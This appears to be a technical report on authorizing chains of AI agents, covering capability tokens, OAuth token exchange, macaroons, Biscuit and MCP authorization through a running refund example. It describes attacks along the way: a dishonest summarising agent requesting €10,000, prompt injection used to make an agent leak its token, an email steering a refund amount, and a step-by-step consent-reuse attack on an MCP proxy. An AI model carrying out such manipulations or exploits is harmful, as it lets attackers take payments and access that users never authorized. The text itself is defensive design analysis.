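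Suppose the text library, Text, enables its privilege for the font file, Font, and then calls a storage library, Cache, which calls the code that opens the file. The Java vendor signed both libraries, so each speaks for Vendor, and the policy contains Vendor ⇒ Font. The file-opening code has received the statement Cache | Text says Ok(Font). The proof goes like this:

1. Cache says that Text says Ok(Font). This is the quotation written out.
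2. Text ⇒ Vendor and Vendor ⇒ Font, so Text ⇒ Font. The statement becomes: Cache says that Font says Ok(Font).
3. Font can allow access to itself, so Cache says Ok(Font).
4. Cache ⇒ Vendor and Vendor ⇒ Font, so Cache ⇒ Font. Therefore Font says Ok(Font).
5. Therefore Ok(Font), and the system opens the file.

If a games company without access to the font had written Cache, step 4 would fail. The stack search would also deny access, because it would reach Cache's frame before the mark on Text's frame. The proof does not depend on the applet that started the chain of calls, because Text authorized the access.

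Wallach and Felten proved that their procedure gives the same answers as the stack search and that every access it allows has a proof in the logic. They also believed that no proof existed for any access it refused, but they hadn't finished proving this. If they were wrong, the procedure could block a legitimate request but couldn't allow an illegitimate one.

Quoting describes Dana's position well. The payments service receives, in effect, "FinanceAgent | Orchestrator | Dana says refund €5,000", and relies on the finance agent alone for what the orchestrator and Dana said. Lampson and colleagues also defined a stronger form, "*B* for *A*", which requires *A* to have delegated to *B* beforehand. An access list can name such a pair as a principal, so the payments service could let "FinanceAgent for Clerks" pay refunds of up to €100 without letting any clerk pay anything directly. This achieves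 what the company wants, but the service needs a reliable way to learn who the clerks are and whether Dana delegated.

### Dana's chain in a token

A stack exists only inside one computer. Wallach and Felten suggested passing the same information as an extra argument with each call, which would also work between computers. Web services now do something similar with signed tokens.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another that records who is acting for whom. Dana logs in and gives the orchestrator a token about herself. The orchestrator sends the company's authorization server this token and one identifying itself, and receives a new token that names Dana as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor. The finance agent then makes the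 same kind of exchange, and its token contains:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "exp": 1796429100,
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "scope": "refund",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://finance-agent.company.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://orchestrator.company.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three entries identify the issuer, the service that should accept the token and the time it expires. The subject, `sub`, is Dana. The outer `act` entry identifies the current actor, the finance agent, and the inner one identifies the actor before it. If the orchestrator had sent only Dana's token in its exchange, the result would have been impersonation as the standard defines it, and the new token would not have included the orchestrator.

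The token now contains the entire chain, but the standard requires the payments service to base its decision only on the top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service can consider Dana and the finance agent but must ignore the orchestrator in that decision.

That matters when the earlier actor is dangerous. Suppose the dishonest summarising agent sends its €10,000 request through the finance agent, in Omar's name. The token lists Omar, then the finance agent, then the summarising agent. Omar and the finance agent are each allowed to pay €10,000, and the standard doesn't let the service refuse because of the third name. An investigator could still find that name in the log.

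The authorization server has more freedom. Omar's original token can include a `may_act` entry, which names a party allowed to act for him. If it names the orchestrator, the server can refuse to give the summarising agent a token in Omar's name. A company can check the whole chain this way, one exchange at a time, before the payments service is involved.

Even so, the `act` entries only identify the actors and have no field for what each was allowed to do. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and validating the chain across several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, their early proposal to the IETF, describes six ways to do this, some of which hide part of the chain from the recipient.

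### Telling the service that an agent is acting

A name in an `act` entry doesn't indicate whether the actor is an ordinary program or an AI agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, argue that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. Their design uses a separate token for each:

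1. The user logs in to an identity provider, which issues a user ID token.
2. The user, or the agent's vendor on the user's behalf, registers the agent with the provider. An agent-ID token describes the agent.
3. The user issues a delegation token, which authorizes that agent to carry out limited tasks.
4. The service checks the user's and agent's tokens with the provider.

The agent's description can also prevent honest mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine site with ordinary credentials. It can't process the specialist's video, so it makes a diagnosis from the text of the patient's file. A description of this limitation would have let the site ask a person to review the video.

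Users would find it tedious to write precise permissions for every task. South and colleagues suggest letting them describe the limits in plain language, such as access to a project's folders but not its financial ones. A language model would translate the description into formal rules, and the user would check the rules before they took effect. South and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may be unreliable and that attackers could target it. They also report the objection that relying on today's login standards could strengthen the large identity providers and make surveillance easier.

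Dana could use such a token to let the orchestrator request refunds of up to €100 on her behalf. The company would have to make sure that she couldn't set the limit to €5,000 instead.

### Fixing the details of a transaction

A token with Dana's name and the word "refund" doesn't protect the amount. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that can. When a request enters a company's systems, a central token service issues a signed token that is valid only for that transaction and lasts minutes at most. The token names the user, the purpose and the program that asked for it, and can include details that must not change. The draft's example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares. Each program passes the token on unchanged, and anyone who receives it can check the signature.

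For Dana's refund, the details could be a payment of €80 to a particular customer. If the finance agent misread the amount as €800, or an attacker changed it along the way, the payments service could detect that the request didn't match the token. The token service could also enforce the €100 limit by refusing to issue a token for €5,000. The draft lets each company decide when to issue tokens and how a program that receives one should use it.

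This works best if someone knows the details at the start. Dana might ask the orchestrator to "refund whatever this customer is owed", and the agents can't know the amount until they have looked at the order. The token service may issue a replacement token that adds details or narrows permissions, but not one that widens them. Tulshibagwale and colleagues caution that replacing tokens often could defeat their purpose. A thief could also reuse an unaltered token until it expired, so the payments service would need to record which transactions it had already paid. That is difficult if several copies of the service run without sharing their records.

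As of August 2026, the IETF's working group had agreed on the draft and planned to submit it for approval in December. A separate proposal, Raut's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds one field for the agent performing the action and another for the person or system that started it. No working group had adopted it when Raut posted the May 2026 version, which was due to expire on 23 November.

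### Crossing into another company

A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain, a group of systems with shared security rules. If another company runs the payments service, it must reject the token. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how to carry the information across:

1. The finance agent asks its own company's authorization server for a grant addressed to the payments company's authorization server.
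2. The first server checks the agent's token and issues a signed grant.
3. The agent presents the grant to the second server, which verifies the signature and issues an access token for the payments service.
4. The agent calls the payments service with that token.

The two companies must have agreed beforehand to trust each other's signatures. Either server may translate the contents, since a person can have different usernames in the two systems. It may also remove details that the other company doesn't need. In one example, a bank tells a payment gateway a customer's transaction limit of $10,000 but not that the customer has a premium account. The servers could pass on Dana's €100 limit the same way, if both companies interpret it identically. The draft doesn't define a format for such limits.

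The second server must refuse the request if it can't identify the subject. Dana wouldn't need permission to make payments, but the payments company would have to recognise her in some form and would lose the convenience of dealing only with the finance agent.

This proposal is further along than transaction tokens. By August 2026 it had passed the IETF's review and was waiting for final editing before publication as a standard. According to the IETF's summary of the review, the proposal has many implementations, including one in Keycloak, an open-source login server.

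### Authority that can only shrink

These tokens carry information about a chain but leave the resource to decide what to do with it. Gallo's continuity rule is an answer to that. Each step *i* in a chain carries a set *C*ᵢ of the actions it may cause for this request. The set starts as *C*₀, which contains what the requester is entitled to cause, and every later step must satisfy two conditions:

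- The step is a genuine continuation of the one before it.
- *C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ, so a step can pass on the same authority or less, but never more.

The theorem is that no step can validly use authority that the request didn't start with. This holds because *C*ₙ ⊆ *C*ₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₀, so anything in *C*ₙ is also in *C*₀. The same inclusions mean that authority dropped at one step can't come back later. If the orchestrator narrows Dana's €100 to €80 and the customer turns out to be owed €90, the finance agent needs a new request.

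The rule doesn't require a party to know who will carry out the next step. An orchestrator can leave a refund in a queue for an agent that hasn't started running yet, which would be awkward with a token tied to a particular agent's key.

The security depends mostly on the assumptions. Gallo assumes that nobody can forge the evidence linking one step to the next, that the component checking each step works correctly, and that *C*₀ is correct. The paper leaves the design of the evidence to other work and doesn't settle what should happen to requests under way when the company withdraws Dana's entitlement. The rule also doesn't catch an agent that passes off Dana's request as its own action, because doing so starts a new chain.

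The payments service still has to check that the finance agent's account can make the payment. Putting the two checks together gives:

allow if and only if (*a*, *r*) ∈ *C*ₙ and (*dₙ*, *a*, *r*) ∈ *P*

This looks similar to the rule at the start of the section, but each party must meet a different requirement. Only the finance agent needs permission at the payments service. Dana just needs to be entitled to cause the refund, and the orchestrator just needs to have received her request and passed it on.

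| Request | What the company wants | Every party needs direct permission | Continuity from what the requester may cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's €80 refund | Pay | Refuses: Dana and the orchestrator have no accounts | Pays |
| Dana's €5,000 refund | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses: *C*₀ stops at €100 |
| Omar's €80 refund | Pay | Refuses: the orchestrator has no account | Pays |
| €10,000 to the summarising agent's author, in Omar's name | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses: *C*₀ covers only reading refunds |

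Requiring every party in the chain to have direct permission blocks all four requests, including the two that the company wants to pay. The continuity rule gives the right result for all four. It also closes Dana's second route, through the invoice agent, because her €100 limit applies to the request on either route.

### Chains that split and join

Gallo's proof covers a single line of steps, but Surapani and colleagues point out that delegation among agents often branches and merges.

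When a chain splits, every branch can obey the rule while the total exceeds an acceptable amount. If the orchestrator authorizes 50 sub-agents to issue one €100 refund each, the effect is the same as when Dana splits a €5,000 refund herself. The subset test compares kinds of action and doesn't count how often each is performed. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such totals among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

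Two chains can also join at one agent. Suppose Dana prepares a €5,000 refund, Omar approves it, and the finance agent receives both messages. Abadi and Fournet intersect the rights of two threads of execution when they join, which here would leave a limit of €100 and block the payment Omar approved. Taking the union would be worse, because Dana could then use anything else Omar's message allowed. It is better to treat Omar's approval as the start of a new chain, whose *C*₀ contains only this €5,000 refund to this customer. The finance agent would then act for Omar, and Dana's message would serve only as a record of why he was asked.

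## Sending the permission with the request

Omar's approval of the €5,000 refund could itself be the permission. He would issue a credential for one refund of €5,000 to this customer, the finance agent would attach it to the payment, and the payments service would check the credential without looking anybody up. With *k* as the credential and Priv(*k*) as the actions it permits, the rule becomes:

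allow(*k*, *a*, *r*) if and only if *k* is genuine and (*a*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*k*)

Neither the immediate caller nor the originating principal appears in this rule.

### Hardy's compiler with capabilities

On most systems, a program asks for a file by name and the operating system looks for a permission that fits. On a capability system, the program has to present a capability, which both names the file and permits its use. Hardy's compiler would work like this:

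1. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability for STAT, the statistics file.
2. A user who runs the compiler passes it a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output.
3. The compiler writes the statistics using the first capability and the debugging output using the second.

To overwrite BILL, the user would have to pass a capability for BILL, and he has none. Typing the file's name doesn't help, because the compiler doesn't open files by name. The user also can't direct the debugging output to STAT, something access lists could not prevent. The compiler could also hold capabilities from twenty sources as easily as from two, whereas "switching hats" only let it choose between two authorities.

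A capability can also permit only some uses of a file. In the Decentralized Identity Foundation's version of the case, the user may read the protected file but not write to it. She can pass on only the permission to read, so the compiler's attempt to write fails.

Unix file descriptors work similarly. When a program opens a file, it receives a descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. In a University of Texas lecture's version of Hardy's case, a launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The compiler can't gain access to another file by guessing a number. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities.

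Hardy reports that his team's capability systems were usually smaller than comparable access-list systems, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms. The team had feared that capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage. Hardy worked for the company behind one of these systems, so he was not a neutral judge. He also warns that systems that added capabilities to existing mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

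### Alice's backup

Karp and colleagues apply the idea to a chain of services. Alice uses a backup service run by Bob and tells it which service holds her data. Bob relies on Carol's copy service, which needs one service to read from and another to write to.

When each service checks its caller's account, the backup works only if Carol has accounts at both the service with Alice's data and the one that stores the backups, which is unlikely. Sending Alice's and Bob's identities with the request would avoid this problem, but Carol could then use every permission that either of them has. Alice could also name a service that Carol may read but Alice may not, and Carol would copy its data for her.

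With permissions that travel with the request, each party holds the following.

| Step | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | May use Bob's service and read her own data | May use Carol's service and write to the backup store | No access to the data or the store |
| Alice calls Bob and passes on permission to read her data | No change | May now also read Alice's data | No change |
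| Bob calls Carol and passes on permission to read the data and write to the store | No change | No change | May read Alice's data and write to the store |
| The copy is finished, and Alice and Bob revoke what they passed on | As at the start | As at the start | As at the start |

Carol receives only the two permissions the job needs. If Alice names a service she isn't allowed to read, she has no read permission to send with the request, so the copy fails.

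Attaching a permission to each argument also catches mistakes. If a user gives a copy program its two files in the wrong order, the program tries to write to the file it has permission only to read, and fails. This protection can fail when credentials refer to a resource by name. *Designating the resource with certificate capabilities* (Karp, 2026) describes what it calls a corner case, in which Bob has one permission to query a resource and another to update it. Bob wants another service to use the query permission for one argument and the update permission for another, but can't indicate which permission goes with which argument.

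### Why the payments service need not know Dana

In their appendix, Karp and colleagues describe how two organisations could set this up. For Dana's refund, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The payments company gives Dana's company a credential that lets it authorise refunds of up to €10,000.
2. Dana logs in to her own company's system, which issues her a credential for refunds of up to €100.
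3. Her credential travels with the request, along with proof that her company was entitled to issue it.
4. The payments service checks both credentials and the amount.

The payments company has no record of Dana and doesn't need one. Under the identity-chaining proposal, it would have to refuse anyone it couldn't identify. The credential can contain a pseudonym for the payments service to log, which Dana's company could later trace to her. When a clerk joins or changes jobs, only the clerk's own company has to update its records.

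This arrangement also makes the company that set the rule "clerks may refund up to €100" responsible for translating it into payment terms. The company can still get the translation wrong, but it can't authorise more than the payments company allowed.

### Macaroons

Holders of a digital credential should be able to narrow it but not widen it again. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) does this with a chain of keyed hashes. A keyed hash, H(*key*, *text*), turns a key and some text into a short value. Anyone who has the key can compute the value, but nobody can recover the key from the value.

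Suppose the payments service has a secret key, *K*. It makes a token, or macaroon, for Dana's company by computing the first three values below. The company then adds two restrictions for Dana:

```
s0 = H(K,  "token 7319")
s1 = H(s0, "action = refund")
s2 = H(s1, "amount <= 10000")
s3 = H(s2, "amount <= 100")
s4 = H(s3, "time < 18:00")
```

Each value is the key for the next. The company received the first three lines of text and *s2*, so it could compute *s3* and *s4* without contacting the payments service. Dana receives all five lines of text, but only the last value, *s4*. Her token travels through the orchestrator and the finance agent to the payments service, which looks up *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the value it received. It then checks that the request meets every restriction.

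| What the payments service receives | Does the last value match? | Does the request meet every restriction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for €80 with Dana's token | Yes | Yes | Pays |
| A request for €5,000 with Dana's token | Yes | No, the limit is €100 | Refuses |
| A request for €5,000 after an agent deletes the €100 limit | No | Not checked | Refuses |
| A request for €5,000 after an agent adds "amount <= 5000" | Yes | No, the €100 limit still applies | Refuses |

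An agent would need *s2* to delete the €100 limit successfully, and only the company and the payments service have it. The company can still use its own, wider token, because the limit applies only to those who receive the narrowed version.

The token gives the result the company wants for both of Dana's requests, and would also do so on the route through the invoice agent. This assumes that neither agent has another credential the payments service accepts. If the finance agent keeps its €10,000 account, it can still use that to pay the €5,000, which is the sort of mixture Hardy warned about.

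The orchestrator can narrow the token further by adding "amount <= 80" and the customer's number before passing it on. If a finance agent then misread the amount as €95, its request would fail the check. However, the token doesn't limit how many times anyone uses it, so the payments service still has to count Dana's refunds.

A macaroon can also require confirmation from another service. In Birgisson and colleagues' example, an online forum gives one of its users access to a file at a storage service, on the condition that a login service confirms who the user is. It works in three steps:

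1. The forum creates a new secret key and adds two encrypted copies of it to the macaroon. The login service can read one copy, which comes with the condition it has to check. The storage service can read the other.
2. The login service checks the user and uses the secret key to make a second macaroon, which might last only minutes.
3. The user sends both macaroons to the storage service, which recovers the secret key and checks the second one.

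The storage service has no direct relationship with the login service and never receives the user's name. The user's software must also tie the second macaroon to the first before sending them. Otherwise, a fake site could collect the confirmation and reuse it. Dana's company could use this method for large refunds by issuing a token that works only with confirmation that Omar has approved the refund.

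Birgisson and colleagues write that the only real advantages of macaroons over some older credentials are efficiency and ease of adoption. They also cite the disadvantage that only the service that issued a macaroon can check it.

### Biscuit and a proposal for AI agents

Biscuit, a newer token, removes this disadvantage by using public-key signatures. Only the holder of a private key can make such a signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to Biscuit's documentation, the issuer signs the first block of restrictions, and each signature also covers the public key for the next block. A holder adds a block by signing it with the matching private key, which comes with the token. The finance agent could therefore check Dana's token before calling the payments service. If the token were a macaroon, the agent would need the service's secret key to check it, and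 that key would also let the agent create its own tokens.

Biscuit also includes a logic language for writing restrictions. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) explains that a macaroon's restriction is a string of bytes, so every developer has to invent a way to write and test it. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts Biscuit, which has versions for several programming languages and released new tools in August 2025.

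In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose using macaroons or Biscuit tokens for AI agents. An agent that hands over part of a task would wrap its credentials in a "Delegation Capability Token" that allows only what that part requires. In their example, the token only allows reading one project's folder on a Google Drive server. The next agent could narrow the token again before handing over part of its own work.

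Tomašev and two colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, would also limit which permissions an agent may pass on. An agent may be good at a task but bad at judging whether another agent is trustworthy, so it might have to ask an outside verifier before delegating. If monitoring detected suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel the tokens all along the chain. The researchers call their suggested additions to agent protocols illustrative and don't report building or testing the tokens.

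### A broker that narrows each token

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built and tested a small system of this kind in *Delegation Without Trust*. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a security product based on the same principles, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

The system has a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. When an agent delegates part of its task, the broker issues a new token that permits only that part, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and records the chain of delegation. Unlike with a macaroon, an agent can't narrow a token by itself, because the broker has to tie each new token to its recipient.

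The main experiment simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When all the agents shared one broad credential, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions every time. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average.

Both numbers in this large reduction follow from the simulation's set-up. The 1.5 actions are the ones delegated to the sub-agent, and the 8,100 are all the actions in the environment. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on these choices. They put more weight on the finding that the set of actions a sub-agent can take doesn't grow when the company adds more tools.

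They also attacked the broker directly. It resisted 11 kinds of attack, such as removing a restriction or using a token derived from a cancelled one, and it accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. Random guesses should almost never work against a keyed hash, so the second test mainly shows that the code had no obvious mistakes. In a further test, as they expected, a stolen token worked if the thief could also pass as the agent it belonged to.

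On a laptop, each decision took about 2.6 microseconds and creating each new token took about 5.4 microseconds. Both times are negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond. A broker on another machine would add network delays.

The experiments used no language model. Dantuluri and Sundi assumed that an attacker already controlled everything the agent did, which is a reasonable way to test whether the broker enforces its limits. But they did not measure how much damage an attacker could still do with the 1.5 actions that remain, or how often narrow tokens would stop agents from finishing legitimate work.

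### Are capabilities just access lists in another form?

Critics have long argued that access lists and capabilities are equivalent. Permissions can be written as a table with a row for each user, a column for each file, and the user's permissions for that file in each cell. An access list is one column of the table and a user's set of capabilities is one row, so both seem to record the same facts.

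Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how permissions change and how programs use them. The owner of a file usually controls its access list, whereas anyone who holds a capability can pass it on. Access lists also have to name their users, so in practice they name accounts instead of individual running programs. With capabilities, two copies of the finance agent could hold different permissions, one for Dana's refund and the other for Omar's.

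Rajani and colleagues later proved that the two approaches differ in a small programming language designed for the purpose. Their access-control rules allowed every program run that their capability rules allowed, and some that the capability rules did not. For example, a program might store a reference to a location it is not permitted to write to. The access-control rules allow this and block only an attempt to write there, whereas the capability rules prevent the program from having the reference.

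### Keeping a permission from spreading

Another objection is that nobody can control where a capability goes once someone has it. Miller and colleagues trace this to a 1984 argument by Boebert about a system with secret and public files. A program that handles secrets may read the public file but not write to it, so that it can't leak them. A second program, which may write to the public file, stores its write capability in that file. The first program reads the capability and can now copy secrets into the file.

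The attack works only if programs can store and read capabilities like ordinary data. Most capability systems don't allow this. They can let a program read a file's data without letting it take capabilities from the file, and they let a program send a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. If no path leads from the orchestrator to Rex's program, Rex can't receive anything from the orchestrator.

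Miller and colleagues concede that the objection is correct for capabilities that work like keys, which a holder can copy and give to anyone. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens work this way. An agent that can read its token can paste it into an email or a web form, and an attacker could use a prompt injection to tell it to do so. The software running the agent can reduce this risk by attaching the token to each call itself and keeping it out of the language model's context.

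### Taking a permission back

Dana might leave the company while an agent still has her token. Miller and colleagues describe a simple way to revoke a capability in systems where programs can forward requests for one another. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol, she creates two small linked programs, F and R. She gives Bob a capability for F, which passes his messages through R to Carol, and keeps control of R. When she tells R to stop forwarding messages, F becomes useless to Bob and to anybody he shared it with.

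This also keeps different people's decisions separate. In an example from Karp and colleagues, Alice and Dave have each arranged for Bob to use a document, but its access list contains only Bob's name. If the owner removes him at Alice's request, he can no longer do Dave's work. With separate permissions, Alice can cancel hers without affecting Dave's.

A token that works like a key can't be switched off in this way, because the holder presents it directly to the resource. Birgisson and colleagues list four alternatives:

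- Issue tokens that last only a short time.
- Require recent proof that the token is still valid.
- Have the resource check a list of cancelled tokens.
- Split the permission into several parts that the holder must collect afresh.

With short-lived tokens, Dana's agents could keep making refunds until 18:00. The other methods can stop them sooner, but they need a service that stays online and keeps its records up to date. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can be that service because every call already goes through it.

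### When somebody steals a token

A macaroon is a bearer token, so it works for whoever has it. If Rex stole Dana's, he could request refunds of up to €100 until it expired. Restrictions can make a stolen token less useful, for example by limiting it to one network address or requiring fresh proof that Dana has logged in.

The broker's tokens offer stronger protection because each works for only one agent, but they require the broker to identify the caller again. The broker still doesn't need an account for Dana, but it must recognise the finance agent, and the token is only as safe as the method used to identify that agent.

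### Attacks that need no new permission

Capabilities don't control what a deputy writes with the capabilities it already has. In one of Rajani and colleagues' examples, a program writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a setting the attacker can change. The attacker never handles a capability for that location but still decides which value is written there.

They prove that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack if neither the deputy's code nor the computer's memory contains a capability for anything the attacker wants to change but can't change directly. This condition is so strict that, in their words, it makes the language "useless for almost all practical purposes". Even Hardy's repaired compiler doesn't meet the condition, because the compiler has to keep a capability for STAT.

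Suppose a customer's email persuades the finance agent to refund €95 instead of €80. Dana's token permits anything up to €100, so the payments service pays. A tighter token would prevent this only if someone sets the amount before an agent reads the email. Rajani and colleagues' remedy is to track where each value came from.

### Using the wrong token

A deputy can also hold the right capabilities but choose the wrong one. In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved that capability systems rule out confused deputies, and William Leslie replied that they don't. A programmer can store a deputy's capabilities in a table and let users choose among them by name, which separates the name from the permission again.

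Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, answered that a deputy is safe if it identifies resources only by capabilities. He added that many ordinary programs don't meet this condition, but most of them are probably safe anyway.

The risk is greater for an agent that works on several requests at once. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026), which extends Gallo's continuity model, accepts that capabilities solve Hardy's problem for a single call but points out that a program in a longer process may hold permissions from several unrelated sources. As Gallo had already argued, the holder of a token can normally use every permission the token grants, even for requests other than the one it came with.

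For example, the finance agent might hold a token from Dana for refunds of up to €100 and one from Omar for refunds of up to €5,000. If it attaches Omar's token to Dana's €5,000 request, the payments service pays because the token is genuine and covers the amount. Under Gallo's continuity rule, the service would refuse if it had reliable evidence of which request the payment belongs to. Omar can also limit the damage by naming the customer and the order in his token. An agent that uses it for the wrong request can then make only the refund he approved.

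## What agent protocols and frameworks check

Omar's token limits the damage only if it reaches the payments service. Agents often call outside services through an MCP server, and MCP's rules forbid the server from forwarding the agent's token.

The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, is the protocol's fifth release, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out OAuth-based rules for credentials. The rules are optional and apply mainly to servers that agents reach over the web. A server that communicates directly with a program on the same machine should instead take its credentials from its environment.

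### One refund, three credentials

Suppose Dana's company puts an MCP server, the refund server, in front of the payments service. Dana asks an agent for an €80 refund, and the agent calls the refund server for the first time:

1. The refund server rejects the call because it has no token. It tells the agent how to find the authorization server, and can also list the scopes the agent needs. A scope is a named permission, such as "refund".
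2. The agent opens Dana's browser at the authorization server and names the refund server as the place where it will use the token.
3. Dana approves, and the authorization server sends a code back through her browser.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token and attaches it to every call.
5. The refund server checks that the token is valid, was issued for this server and covers the request.
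6. The refund server calls the payments service with a different token, which the payments company's authorization server issued.

| Hop | Credential | What the recipient checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dana → agent | Her company login, which MCP doesn't govern | Whether Dana may use the agent |
| Agent → refund server | A token for the refund server, issued with Dana's approval | Whether the token is valid, is meant for this server and has the right scopes |
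| Refund server → payments service | A separate token from the payments company | What that token's account may do |

Dana has no account at the payments service, so the refund server has to use its own account. We'll assume this account has the same €10,000 limit as the finance agent's. The refund server can identify Dana from her token, but the payments service can't, so the refund server must enforce her €100 limit.

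Omar could link his own account at the payments company to the refund server. The payments service would then check his permissions, but it still couldn't identify which agent had called the refund server. An agent can also run on its own credentials, with no user involved. The token then doesn't show the refund server whether anybody asked for the refund.

### Getting a wider token

The specification lets a server decide which scopes a call needs based on the call's arguments. The refund server could accept "refund" for amounts up to €100 and require "large-refund" above that. If Dana asked for €5,000, the server would refuse and return the name of the missing scope. The agent would then request a new token with that scope, which the authorization server could issue for Omar but not for Dana.

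This would give the right result for both of Dana's requests, but the company would have to invent the scopes and program both servers to use them. In *Who's Driving?*, Inckot lists standard scopes for individual tools among the things MCP lacks. Inckot works for Runlayer, which sells a gateway that fills some of these gaps.

The new token also keeps the old permissions. The specification tells the agent to request every scope it has asked for before, plus the ones it now needs:

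*S*new = *S*old ∪ *S*needed

This saves the user from losing access needed for other work, but the token usually gains permissions as the agent does more. After Omar's agent has made one large refund, it can make others with the same token until the token expires. In Inckot's example, a user asks an agent to summarise some emails. If the token covers the whole mailbox, the agent can also use it to send mail, because the token doesn't record why the user granted it.

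### Why a token must name its server

MCP requires the agent to name the intended server when it requests a token, and requires each server to reject tokens meant for other servers. So someone who took over a calendar server couldn't use Omar's calendar token to request refunds.

The refund server also may not forward the agent's token to the payments service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that call. A companion guide, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, gives several reasons:

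- The payments service might wrongly assume that the refund server had checked the token.
- If the refund server forwards tokens without checking them, a thief with a stolen token can use it as a route to the payments service.
- The payments service's log may attribute the request to somebody other than the refund server, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

These rules remove the danger INNOQ described of forwarding tokens, but they leave the payments service able to check only its immediate caller. It can identify the refund server, and perhaps a linked account such as Omar's, but it receives no verified statement that Dana made the request or that a particular agent passed it on.

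Tokens issued under OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, could name both the user and the agent acting for them. MCP doesn't require the standard. In May 2026, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* reported that a request to add explicit support was still open and that companies were improvising at this point in the chain.

The July version also removed sessions from MCP, so a server that has to keep track of a half-prepared refund gives the agent a reference number, which the agent sends back with its next call. If Rex guessed Omar's number, a server that checked only the number would let him continue Omar's refund. The Model Context Protocol guide forbids servers to treat possession of the number as proof of identity, and recommends tying it to the user named in the token. Unlike a capability, the number identifies the refund without giving permission to continue it.

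### How a stranger inherits Omar's consent

Many outside services require each client program to register in advance. An MCP server that connects agents to such a service often registers once and uses the same client identity for all of them. The security guide calls this kind of server a proxy and describes an attack on it. If the refund server is the proxy, Rex can attack Omar like this:

1. Omar connects his usual agent. The payments company asks whether the refund server may act for him, and he agrees.
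2. The payments company stores a cookie in Omar's browser to remember his answer.
3. Rex registers a new client with the refund server and gives his own web address as the place to send authorization codes. He then sends Omar a link that starts an authorization request for this client.
4. Omar clicks the link. The refund server sends his browser to the payments company, using the same client identity as before.
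5. The payments company finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
6. The refund server issues an authorization code for Rex's client, and Omar's browser delivers it to Rex's address.
7. Rex exchanges the code for an access token to the refund server.
8. Rex can now use the payments service through the refund server as Omar, with a limit of €10,000.

The attack works only if the proxy uses one fixed identity at the outside service, the proxy lets new clients register themselves, the outside service remembers consent in a cookie, and the proxy doesn't ask the user to consent to each new client. As in cross-site request forgery, Rex relies on Omar's browser sending that cookie automatically.

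The rule about naming the intended server doesn't help, because Rex's token is for the refund server. MCP also requires PKCE, a protection that lets only the client that started an authorization request exchange the resulting code for a token. PKCE doesn't help either, because Rex's client started the request.

The payments company remembers that Omar approved the refund server, but nobody asked him about Rex's client. MCP requires the proxy to fill this gap by keeping its own record of which clients each user has approved. With *u* as the user and *c* as the client, the proxy may send the browser to the payments company only if:

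(*u*, *c*) ∈ *Approved*

If the pair is missing, the proxy must first show a consent page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. Omar could then notice that the client and address are unfamiliar. The proxy must also prevent other sites from submitting or framing this page, and reject any return address that doesn't exactly match the registered one.

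MCP's maintainers have deprecated the self-registration that Rex used, but some servers still support it. The preferred replacement identifies a client by a web address where the client publishes its details. Rex could publish such a page too, so a proxy that accepts any address should still ask Omar to approve each client.

### Servers that skip the checks

Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% of the servers offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

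The study predates the July revision, which may have led some operators to fix their servers. But operators have to keep up with rules that change often. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, counts five stages in the protocol's history and warns that older servers may have fallen behind.

### When one agent calls another

MCP mainly connects agents to tools. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that agents use to give tasks to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, and its first stable version appeared in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry coalition. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and which credentials it accepts.

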